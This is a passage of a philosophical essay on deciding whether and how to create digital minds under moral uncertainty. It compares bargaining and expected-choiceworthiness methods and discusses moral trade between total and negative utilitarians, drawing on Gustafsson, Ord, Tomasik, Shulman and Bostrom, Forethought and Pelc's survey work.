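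If the first theory is true, the new argument has a 60% chance of favoring it, because evidence is more likely to favor a true theory than a false one. Her expected value on the first theory is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the other option would have given her 4. The same calculation applies to the second theory, so her policy is worse on both, and we can see this without comparing the theories. The result holds whenever the new argument moves her credence by less than 25 percentage points.

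Variance normalization over the available options leads to the same policy, because with two options it always follows the more credible view. The same is true of range normalization, of choosing the option most likely to be right, and of the Borda rule, which scores each option by how many others it beats. Gustafsson argues that this is a general problem for methods that avoid comparing value across theories.

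The figures for digital minds closely match his case. Suppose her colleagues will ask her to choose between full and safeguarded creation if the new argument favors the total view, and between no creation and safeguarded creation if it favors the negative view. If she follows the more credible view, she creates all the minds without safeguards in the first case and none in the second. This policy has an expected value of 0.594 on the total view and −0.004 on the negative view, while always choosing safeguarded creation would give 0.950 and −0.0001. Following the more credible view is therefore worse on both views unless the new argument leaves her at least 96% sure of one of them. Nash bargaining over each choice separately does better, with 0.736 and −0.0024, but is still worse than safeguarded creation on both views.

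Letting the argument determine which options she has is a little artificial, so Gustafsson gives a second case in which a separate random event determines them. One option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the alternative is worth 6 on both. If the argument raises her credence in one theory to 60%, following the more credible theory gives 5.3 on each theory, while always taking the alternative gives 6. With digital minds, a coin could decide which of the two choices her colleagues present. Following the more credible view would then be worth 0.772 and −0.002, again worse on both views than always choosing safeguarded creation.

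This problem arises only because each decision leaves out one of the three options. If she could always choose between full, safeguarded and no creation, both variance normalization and Nash bargaining with the frontier's worst values would recommend safeguarded creation at 60% credence in either view. But people often have to accept or reject a plan that somebody else has drawn up.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate stays fixed. On the scale of the original table, she would choose full creation if the argument favored the total view and safeguarded creation if it favored the negative view. Compared with always having safeguards, this policy is better on the total view (0.974) and worse on the negative view (−0.004), so it isn't worse on both.

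### When there is no way back

An early decision against creating minds is easier to revise than one in favor. Someone who does not build the computers and later becomes convinced of the total view can still create the minds, although she will have lost some time. If she instead creates them and later becomes convinced of the negative view, she can stop further suffering by shutting them down, but she cannot undo the suffering that has already happened. If she still has some credence in the total view, she also has a strong reason not to end trillions of happy lives.

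Delay may not matter much, even to total utilitarians. According to *Astronomical waste*, a LessWrong page on the potential humanity loses by delaying space settlement, the resources lost each year are tiny compared with the total. Total utilitarians should therefore care more about keeping the chance to settle space than about settling it quickly. Waiting is still risky for them if others might use the resources first, or if a society used to leaving space empty might never reconsider.

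Expected choiceworthiness can measure the value of waiting. Suppose the negative view's figures count 1,000 times as much as in the original table, and someone has 10% credence in the total view. Safeguarded creation has an expected value of about 0.005, which is just enough to justify creating the minds now. But suppose a year of study is equally likely to move her credence to 19% or to 1%. If she waits, she can create the minds in the first case, for an expected value of about 0.1, and create none in the second. Waiting therefore has an expected value of about 0.05, ten times that of acting now, so she should wait even if the delay lost most of the minds' value.

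On the original scale, waiting is worth much less. Someone with 25% credence in the total view, who expects a year of study to move it to 40% or 10%, gains only about 1% by waiting. She would create the minds either way, so the study would affect only whether she builds the safeguards. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to wait when new arguments might reverse the decision to create minds at all, but a weak one when they would only change the details.

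Bargaining methods make it harder to judge when to stop waiting. The negative utilitarian side gets its preferred outcome while the delay lasts, so it always has a reason to ask for another year of study, whatever the study is likely to find.

Compromises also become lopsided when only one side's concession is permanent. In safeguarded creation, the negative side gives up an empty universe, and the total side agrees to spend 5% of the resources on safeguards. Suppose that after creating the minds the person becomes 98% sure of the total view. Nash bargaining with the frontier's worst values would then require her to remove the safeguards from about half the minds, which she can easily do. If her credence in the total view falls to 0.5% instead, the same rule would require her to leave half the resources unused, which she can now do only by shutting down half the minds. Removing the safeguards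 would break a promise if the bargain were between two people, but a single person who removes them has only changed her mind. She could protect the negative side's part of the bargain by building the safeguards into the minds so deeply that nobody could remove them, but she would then be deciding now to ignore arguments she hasn't heard yet.

### What a consistent policy would cost

A person could be consistent by striking a single bargain that covers her whole lifetime. The imagined delegates would agree on a plan for every choice she might face, every fact she might learn and every way her credences might change, each weighted by its probability. This would settle how to group decisions and avoid Gustafsson's dominated sequences, since no delegate would accept a plan when another was better for everyone. But no one can list all those possibilities, let alone assign probabilities to them.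 Her treatment of digital minds would also depend on guesses she made when she was young about charities, wars and astronomy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that a usable theory needs small-world approximations that agree with its grand-world answer, and the Nash rule doesn't have them.

A more manageable policy is to make agreements as the need arises and keep them. Philosophers call sticking to an earlier plan "resolute choice", and it would have prevented the losses in Gustafsson's cases. Gustafsson objects that it requires a person to ignore moral evidence she received after making the plan, which hardly seems conscientious, and that it gives special authority to one moment in her life for no clear reason. In the fund example, it would also make her spend everything on relief even though she is 90% sure that new minds would be better. Lloyd's model includes contracts about the future,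 so it has to specify how far they bind a person as her evidence and credences change.

As a middle course, she could keep only the agreements the sides would have made if they had known the facts she knows now. In the small universe, the total side would never have given up its share, so she would spend 10% of the fund on relief and 90% on minds. Agreements about how many minds to create and how well to protect them would survive, because they didn't depend on ignorance of the facts. The drawback is that the sides can no longer bet on the size of the universe, although both expected to gain from the bet. The rule also covers only new facts, so it doesn't settle whether an agreement made at 50% credence should still hold at 98%.

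She could also limit how much she bargains over at once, and a natural way to do this is to group decisions that affect the same minds. That would put the number of minds and their safeguards together, since safeguards are useless without minds, but it would leave out the relief fund. Both sides would do worse, with the negative side getting 0.25 instead of 0.49. Defenders of bargaining can reply that everyone who makes plans has to draw lines like this, even people with no moral doubts. That is true, but a person who is sure of her morality doesn't change her mind about what is right when she draws the line somewhere else. Under bargaining, anyone who dislikes the answer about safeguards can look for a grouping that gives a different one.

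Gustafsson is drawn to maximizing expected choiceworthiness with a single, permanent exchange rate. He thinks any such rate is arbitrary, but keeping it fixed at least prevents choices that are worse on every view. For digital minds, this arbitrariness is a serious drawback, because the rate can determine whether a person builds the safeguards or creates any minds at all, and she would have to keep whichever rate she happened to pick. The only alternative Gustafsson mentions is that rationality might require certainty about morality, which would remove the need for a rate but wouldn't tell her which view to be certain of.

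## Whether a compromise between real parties would hold

When two groups hold the two views, instead of one undecided person weighing both, either group can cheat the other, and the terms each can insist on depend on what it controls.

### Trade between people who disagree about morality

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes a kind of exchange that is possible only because people's moral views differ. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how animals suffer on farms, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to these charities, and he eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that she will give 1% of her income and he will stop eating meat. Both think the world is better for it, though neither has changed their mind about animals or poverty.

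Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which both support. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each would then value the two campaign gifts together as much as a $500 gift to their own side. Each would still prefer the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

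Total utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians are well placed to trade, because safeguards sacrifice little of what the total side values and remove nearly everything the negative side objects to.

Both sides must prefer the trade to what would happen without it, which Ord calls the default. When the parties are real groups rather than one person's moral views, the default depends on who can build digital minds, who can stop others from building them, and who would win a fight.

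### Compromise instead of a contest for everything

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that people who want to reduce suffering should prefer compromise to a winner-takes-all contest. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on all of the universe that humanity can reach.

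Winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth 0, so with equal chances the contest is worth an average of 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites, and some might accept lifelike robots that feel no pain. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. If each side finds this about 60% as good as total victory, both get 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

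Tomasik also considers a contest that the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, which makes it worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. He assumes a curve of possible deals on which each further concession takes more from the side making it than the one before, and applies the Nash rule with the contest as the disagreement point. The ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both gain, but the welfarists get much less than they would if the two sides were equally likely to win.

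In the same essay, Tomasik compares suffering programs to pollution. People who object to a factory's smoke can pay the owner to use a cleaner process, and negative utilitarians could likewise compensate others for using programs that don't suffer, even if these cost slightly more. The compensation would be stars and planets that the negative utilitarians might otherwise have controlled. He also imagines a more modest compromise over a company that trains robots with a very effective but painful method. After a long fight, the legislature allows the method only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it.

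### Weighting by power

Tomasik's compromises weight each side by its chance of winning, which depends on its money, political influence, technology and rate of growth. He thinks the small movement to help wild animals may grow a lot, so it shouldn't settle early for too little. Waiting is risky, though. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and two years later the stock market valued it at less than that.

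Weighting by credence can give a very different result from weighting by power. In the running example, someone who finds the total and strict negative views equally plausible would protect all the digital minds under most of the bargaining methods. But suppose that negative utilitarians hold only 0.5% of the power. Total utilitarians then face a 0.5% chance of losing a future worth 0.99 to them, an expected loss of about 0.005. To avoid that loss, they would accept safeguards on at most an eighth of the minds. At least seven eighths would go unprotected, even though the arguments for the two views are as strong as before.

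Tomasik dislikes that compromises reflect the parties' relative power, but he sees no way around it. People can still care about the weak as much as the strong when they decide what to ask for. An undecided person in such a negotiation could therefore use her credences to decide what she wants, but how much of it she got would depend on her side's power.

A deal is usually possible because, as with shares of the resources, both sides gain from safeguards for everyone whenever the total side's chance of winning is between about 1% and 96%. But overconfidence can prevent a deal, which Tomasik suggests is one reason rivals don't compromise more often. For example, if the negative side thinks the chances are even, it will want safeguards for at least half the minds, but if the total side is 99% sure that it would win, it will offer them for at most a quarter.

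Some people would rather fight than compromise, even with accurate estimates. Tomasik imagines somebody who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To her, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so she prefers a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Total utilitarians, for whom value rises in proportion to resources, have no such reason to gamble. Other people consider some values sacred, and offering them money makes them less willing to give way. They are more open to a deal if the other side concedes something sacred in return, so a negative utilitarian who thinks no compensation could justify torture may be easier to win over with a promise to relieve other suffering than with an offer of planets.

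### Keeping each side to its promises

Ord considers insufficient trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust, and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Contracts can help with the first problem but not the second. With digital minds, total utilitarians have their own reasons to spend up to about 1% of the resources on safeguards, so negative utilitarians can't easily tell how much extra protection their concessions have gained. Total utilitarians can't be sure that their opponents would have managed to block the project. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest between friends and over short periods, such as a year. It would be much harder to establish in a settlement between opponents about the whole future.

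Utilitarians also have a particular problem with factual trust. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal when nobody can enforce it and their reputation won't suffer. Once the negative side has stood aside, the total side can skip the safeguards and gain 0.0401. The negative side also has a motive to cheat, because if it got control of the computers, it could painlessly shut down every mind and prevent the last 0.0001 of suffering.

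As one remedy, Ord suggests that each side hand over a deposit that it loses if it breaks the deal. With a large enough deposit, even a small chance of discovery is a deterrent, but here the deposit would have to be very large. If the negative side had a 10% chance of discovering that the safeguards were missing, the total side would have to risk losing about 40% of all the resources. If the chance were below 4%, even risking everything wouldn't be enough.

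The chance of discovery might well be that low. Victoria can ask for Paul's shopping receipts, and an inspector could check that a safeguard was installed, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a digital mind is suffering. Suppose that suffering in the running example comes in hours as intense as the happy ones. About ten hours in every thousand would be bad without safeguards, and about one in every ten thousand with them. An inspector who could recognize a bad hour would need to sample only a few thousand hours to tell whether the safeguards were working.

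Distance makes inspection harder still. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Delegates sent from the edge as radio signals would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to travel back. He roughly estimates that there would be time for 10,000 such rounds before the expansion of the universe pulled the galaxies too far apart. Inspectors could travel the same way, but a galaxy that had broken the agreement could destroy them. Tomasik thinks it would be better for each galaxy to have supporters of every side, who could watch one another. He also thinks that the easiest time to agree is before anyone sets out, though he doubts that minds which learn and change for billions of years would keep their original goals.

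Better technology could remove some of these obstacles. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests that superintelligent AI could write contracts that nobody can break and find beneficial trades that people would overlook. But a contract to prevent suffering would still need a way to test whether a digital mind is suffering. If the AI could not provide one, the contract could only require particular safeguards, and the total utilitarian side would have a reason to install the cheapest ones that met its wording.

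The sides could also create the minds in stages. Ord notes that if people can check on each other and call off a deal, each has a reason to behave well now to keep the deal going. Suppose the total side may create a tenth of the population at a time, and if the negative side catches it cheating, the two sides fight over the remainder with equal chances. The total side would gain 0.004 by skipping the safeguards in the first stage. If it were caught, the other nine tenths would be worth about 0.45 to it instead of 0.85, so a 1% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. In the last stage it would have no later stages to lose, so the sides would do better not to fix the number of stages in advance. The negative side must also still be strong enough to fight when the later stages come.

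### When the new minds have claims and votes

That last condition may fail, because the digital minds could change who has power. Shulman and Bostrom consider a tax-funded basic income to which digital minds have as strong a claim as humans. If the minds multiplied quickly, equal payments would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If payments instead went where they did the most good, they would go to the minds that are cheapest to support, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. And if every mind had a vote, the digital majority would control the payments and the laws on property.

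The same change can affect an agreement between total and negative utilitarians. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched and agree on safeguards for everyone. The total side then creates trillions of minds, most of which support it, and the negative side's share of power falls to 1%. If they negotiate again, the negative side can get safeguards for at most a quarter of the minds, and suffering comes to about 0.0076. If it had fought at the start, the expected suffering would have been 0.005. So if nothing binds the total side to the original terms, the negative side should refuse the deal whenever it expects to end up with less than about 2% of the power.

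The new minds might also defend the safeguards, since they are the ones who would suffer without them. Shulman and Bostrom want to ensure something like this, though their concern is to protect humans from being outnumbered. They suggest creating a large majority of very happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design the next generation of minds. They add that societies could limit the political power of copies. If humans could duplicate themselves, we would probably change our constitutions so that nobody could win an election by making the most clones, perhaps by having the original and all the copies share one vote.

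Shulman and Bostrom judge whether such measures are fair by asking whether we would accept them for beings that weren't digital. They hold that two beings have the same moral status if they work in the same way, have the same experiences and differ only in what they are made of or how they came into existence. Limits on voting by clones pass this test, because we would apply them to humans too. Lasting privileges for humans are harder to defend, and they ask whether such privileges would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They reply that we already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

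Designing minds to approve of the arrangement is more troubling. Parents teach children their values, but many people would object to altering a child's genes to guarantee that she held particular values, because this shapes her without involving her own mind or will. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a human child has a natural default that can be left alone, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. They add that an engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the ones her parents chose, while a designer could give a digital mind preferences that fit together.

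These replies make it easier to accept that designers will choose a mind's preferences, but they don't show that the mind's approval then counts for much. Designers could make minds that approve of a cruel arrangement as easily as minds that approve of a fair one. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought warns that people could build digital minds that never complain, and even enjoy kinds of servitude that might still be bad. This matters especially to negative utilitarians because complaints are among the few signs of suffering an inspector could look for, and a population designed to be content with its safeguards might not complain when they failed.

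### Threats and other obstacles to trade

Paying people not to cause suffering can encourage them to start. Ord imagines somebody who sees nothing wrong with eating meat and starts eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if the offers made things worse. But that wouldn't prevent threats, which people can make without waiting for an offer.

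In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Even if he gives in and no animals suffer, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't looked deeply into threats, and that there is little public writing about them because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

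Strict negative utilitarians would be the easiest people to threaten. In the running example, someone who filled 1% of the resources with miserable minds would cause as much suffering as full creation, and a hundred times as much as safeguarded creation. A threatener who didn't care about suffering would lose only the use of that 1% by doing this. A strict negative utilitarian would give up almost anything to prevent it, as long as the threatener didn't use the resources gained to cause more suffering.

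A threat works by changing the disagreement point. If the two sides fight with equal chances, the negative side expects a loss of 0.005. If the total side commits to filling 51% of the resources with misery after a win, that expected loss rises to about 0.26, and the Nash rule recommends full creation without safeguards. Adding mass misery to the list of options had the same effect earlier, but there it resulted from how we described the choice, and here somebody has a motive to add it. Total utilitarians themselves could hardly make this threat credible, because they hate the misery too and their own expected value without a deal would fall from 0.495 to slightly below zero. The danger comes mainly from people who care little about anyone's suffering.

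Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that threats could destroy much of the value of a future built on trade. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, then even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could cancel most of what is good. People with sound moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill want to prevent threats even if that means giving up something else of value, but they are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that did so, or that it would last. Total utilitarians have a strong reason to support such a system, because mass misery is as bad on their view as on the negative view.

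*Convergence and Compromise* describes other obstacles. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the right moral view. Under majority rule, most people could ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority, and a total utilitarian might fear such a ban on creating digital minds. Compromise may also take more resources as people get richer. Most people today want things they can have enough of, so they might be content with a small share of what humanity could reach. Once they are very rich, they may be left with wishes that no amount of resources can satisfy.

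### Is preventing suffering a moral public good?

Some things, such as a lighthouse, are worth paying for only if many people pay together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* extends this idea to things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries.

The article imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with something everybody values, such as a civilization of happy people. Each values her own simulations 1,000 times as much as the shared good and cares nothing for other people's simulations. Acting alone, they would all choose simulations. If they all choose the shared good instead, each gives up something worth 1,000 to her and gets a million galaxies worth 1 each, so everyone is 1,000 times better off. A trade between two people who each adjust their own galaxy to suit the other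 can at most double what each gets.

A strict negative utilitarian would see no value in this particular shared good. But people of many moral views want to prevent suffering, and Forethought mentions an end to factory farming as something people might value in this way. With digital minds, for example, suppose that the simulations in the million galaxies suffer as much as the minds in the running example, and that safeguards take up 5% of the resources. Suppose also that each owner cares 1,000 times as much about her simulations' happiness as about preventing the same amount of suffering in any galaxy. If only one owner adds safeguards, she gives up 50 and gains about 0.01. If all the owners add them, each gives up 50 and gains 9,900. With these figures, each owner gains more than she gives up from safeguards everywhere if there are more than about 5,000 owners.

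Preventing suffering can be a moral public good, and ordinary people who care about it a little might together pay for much more prevention than they would alone. This doesn't help in bargaining with convinced total utilitarians, who already give full weight to suffering and happiness everywhere and so have no selfish projects to give up. Negative utilitarians would still have to offer them something in return for safeguards.

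The owners also have a reason to let everybody else pay for shared goods. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts would solve this problem, but found that it was surprisingly hard to avoid. With advanced technology, people might even alter their minds so that they no longer valued a shared good and didn't have to contribute. Governments solve the problem by taxing people, so Forethought favors spreading power widely and letting a government tax everyone for goods that they vote for. A negative utilitarian has reason to be wary of this, because voters might choose a vast happy population without good safeguards, and she would then have to help pay for suffering that she had voted against.

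Forethought is also unsure how far the argument extends. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does, so cooperation wouldn't make them give more. Forethought adds that cooperation could give a group's enemies a way to threaten all its members at once, with something they all dislike. It doubts that the group would be worse off overall, but thinks members who care mainly about avoiding bad outcomes might be, since they would bear the risk of threats and get less of the benefit.

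### Would people agree to trade?

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft, Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, reports two survey experiments with about 4,300 US respondents in the run-up to the 2024 presidential election. He tested trades like the one between Rebecca and Christopher, in which two opponents who each plan to donate to their own cause agree to send the money to a neutral cause instead. He chose trades between direct opponents because he expected them to be the hardest to accept. One experimental dispute was between Democrats and Republicans, and the other was between supporters and opponents of abortion rights. To find neutral causes, he looked in a large national survey for opinions that had little to do with party, and settled on areas such as nature conservation and human and animal health.

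Large majorities were open to trading in both disputes, though more so over party politics than over abortion. People with strong views were less willing. Pelc had predicted this, because someone with strong views can expect a randomly chosen opponent to care less than she does, and so to give up less in a trade. People were no keener to trade with a more committed opponent, though the same reasoning implies they should have been. Pelc suggests they may dislike dealing with such opponents at all.

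The most common practical worry, especially among people with strong views, was whether the other side would be honest and keep its promise. Discomfort with treating moral beliefs as goods for sale came next. In one part of the study, Pelc tried to make trading seem normal by describing how members of Congress trade votes, but this made people less willing to trade. A government that presented an agreement on digital minds as ordinary political bargaining might lose support in the same way.

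Respondents who judged actions by their consequences were more open to trade than those who relied on moral rules. Total and negative utilitarians judge everything by its consequences, so they should be among the people most willing to make a deal, although Ord's point about breaking unenforced deals suggests that they may also be among the most likely to break one. The surveys measured only willingness to trade, and they concerned donations. Respondents worried about cheating even though donations leave receipts, and they would have more reason to worry about safeguards that nobody could properly check.

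Pelc also argues that political polarization leaves less to trade, because people who disagree about one issue increasingly disagree about all the others. A deal on digital minds is possible because the negative side is indifferent to happiness. If the creation of digital minds became a party issue, its opponents might come to object to happy minds as well as suffering ones, and safeguards would no longer be enough to win them over.
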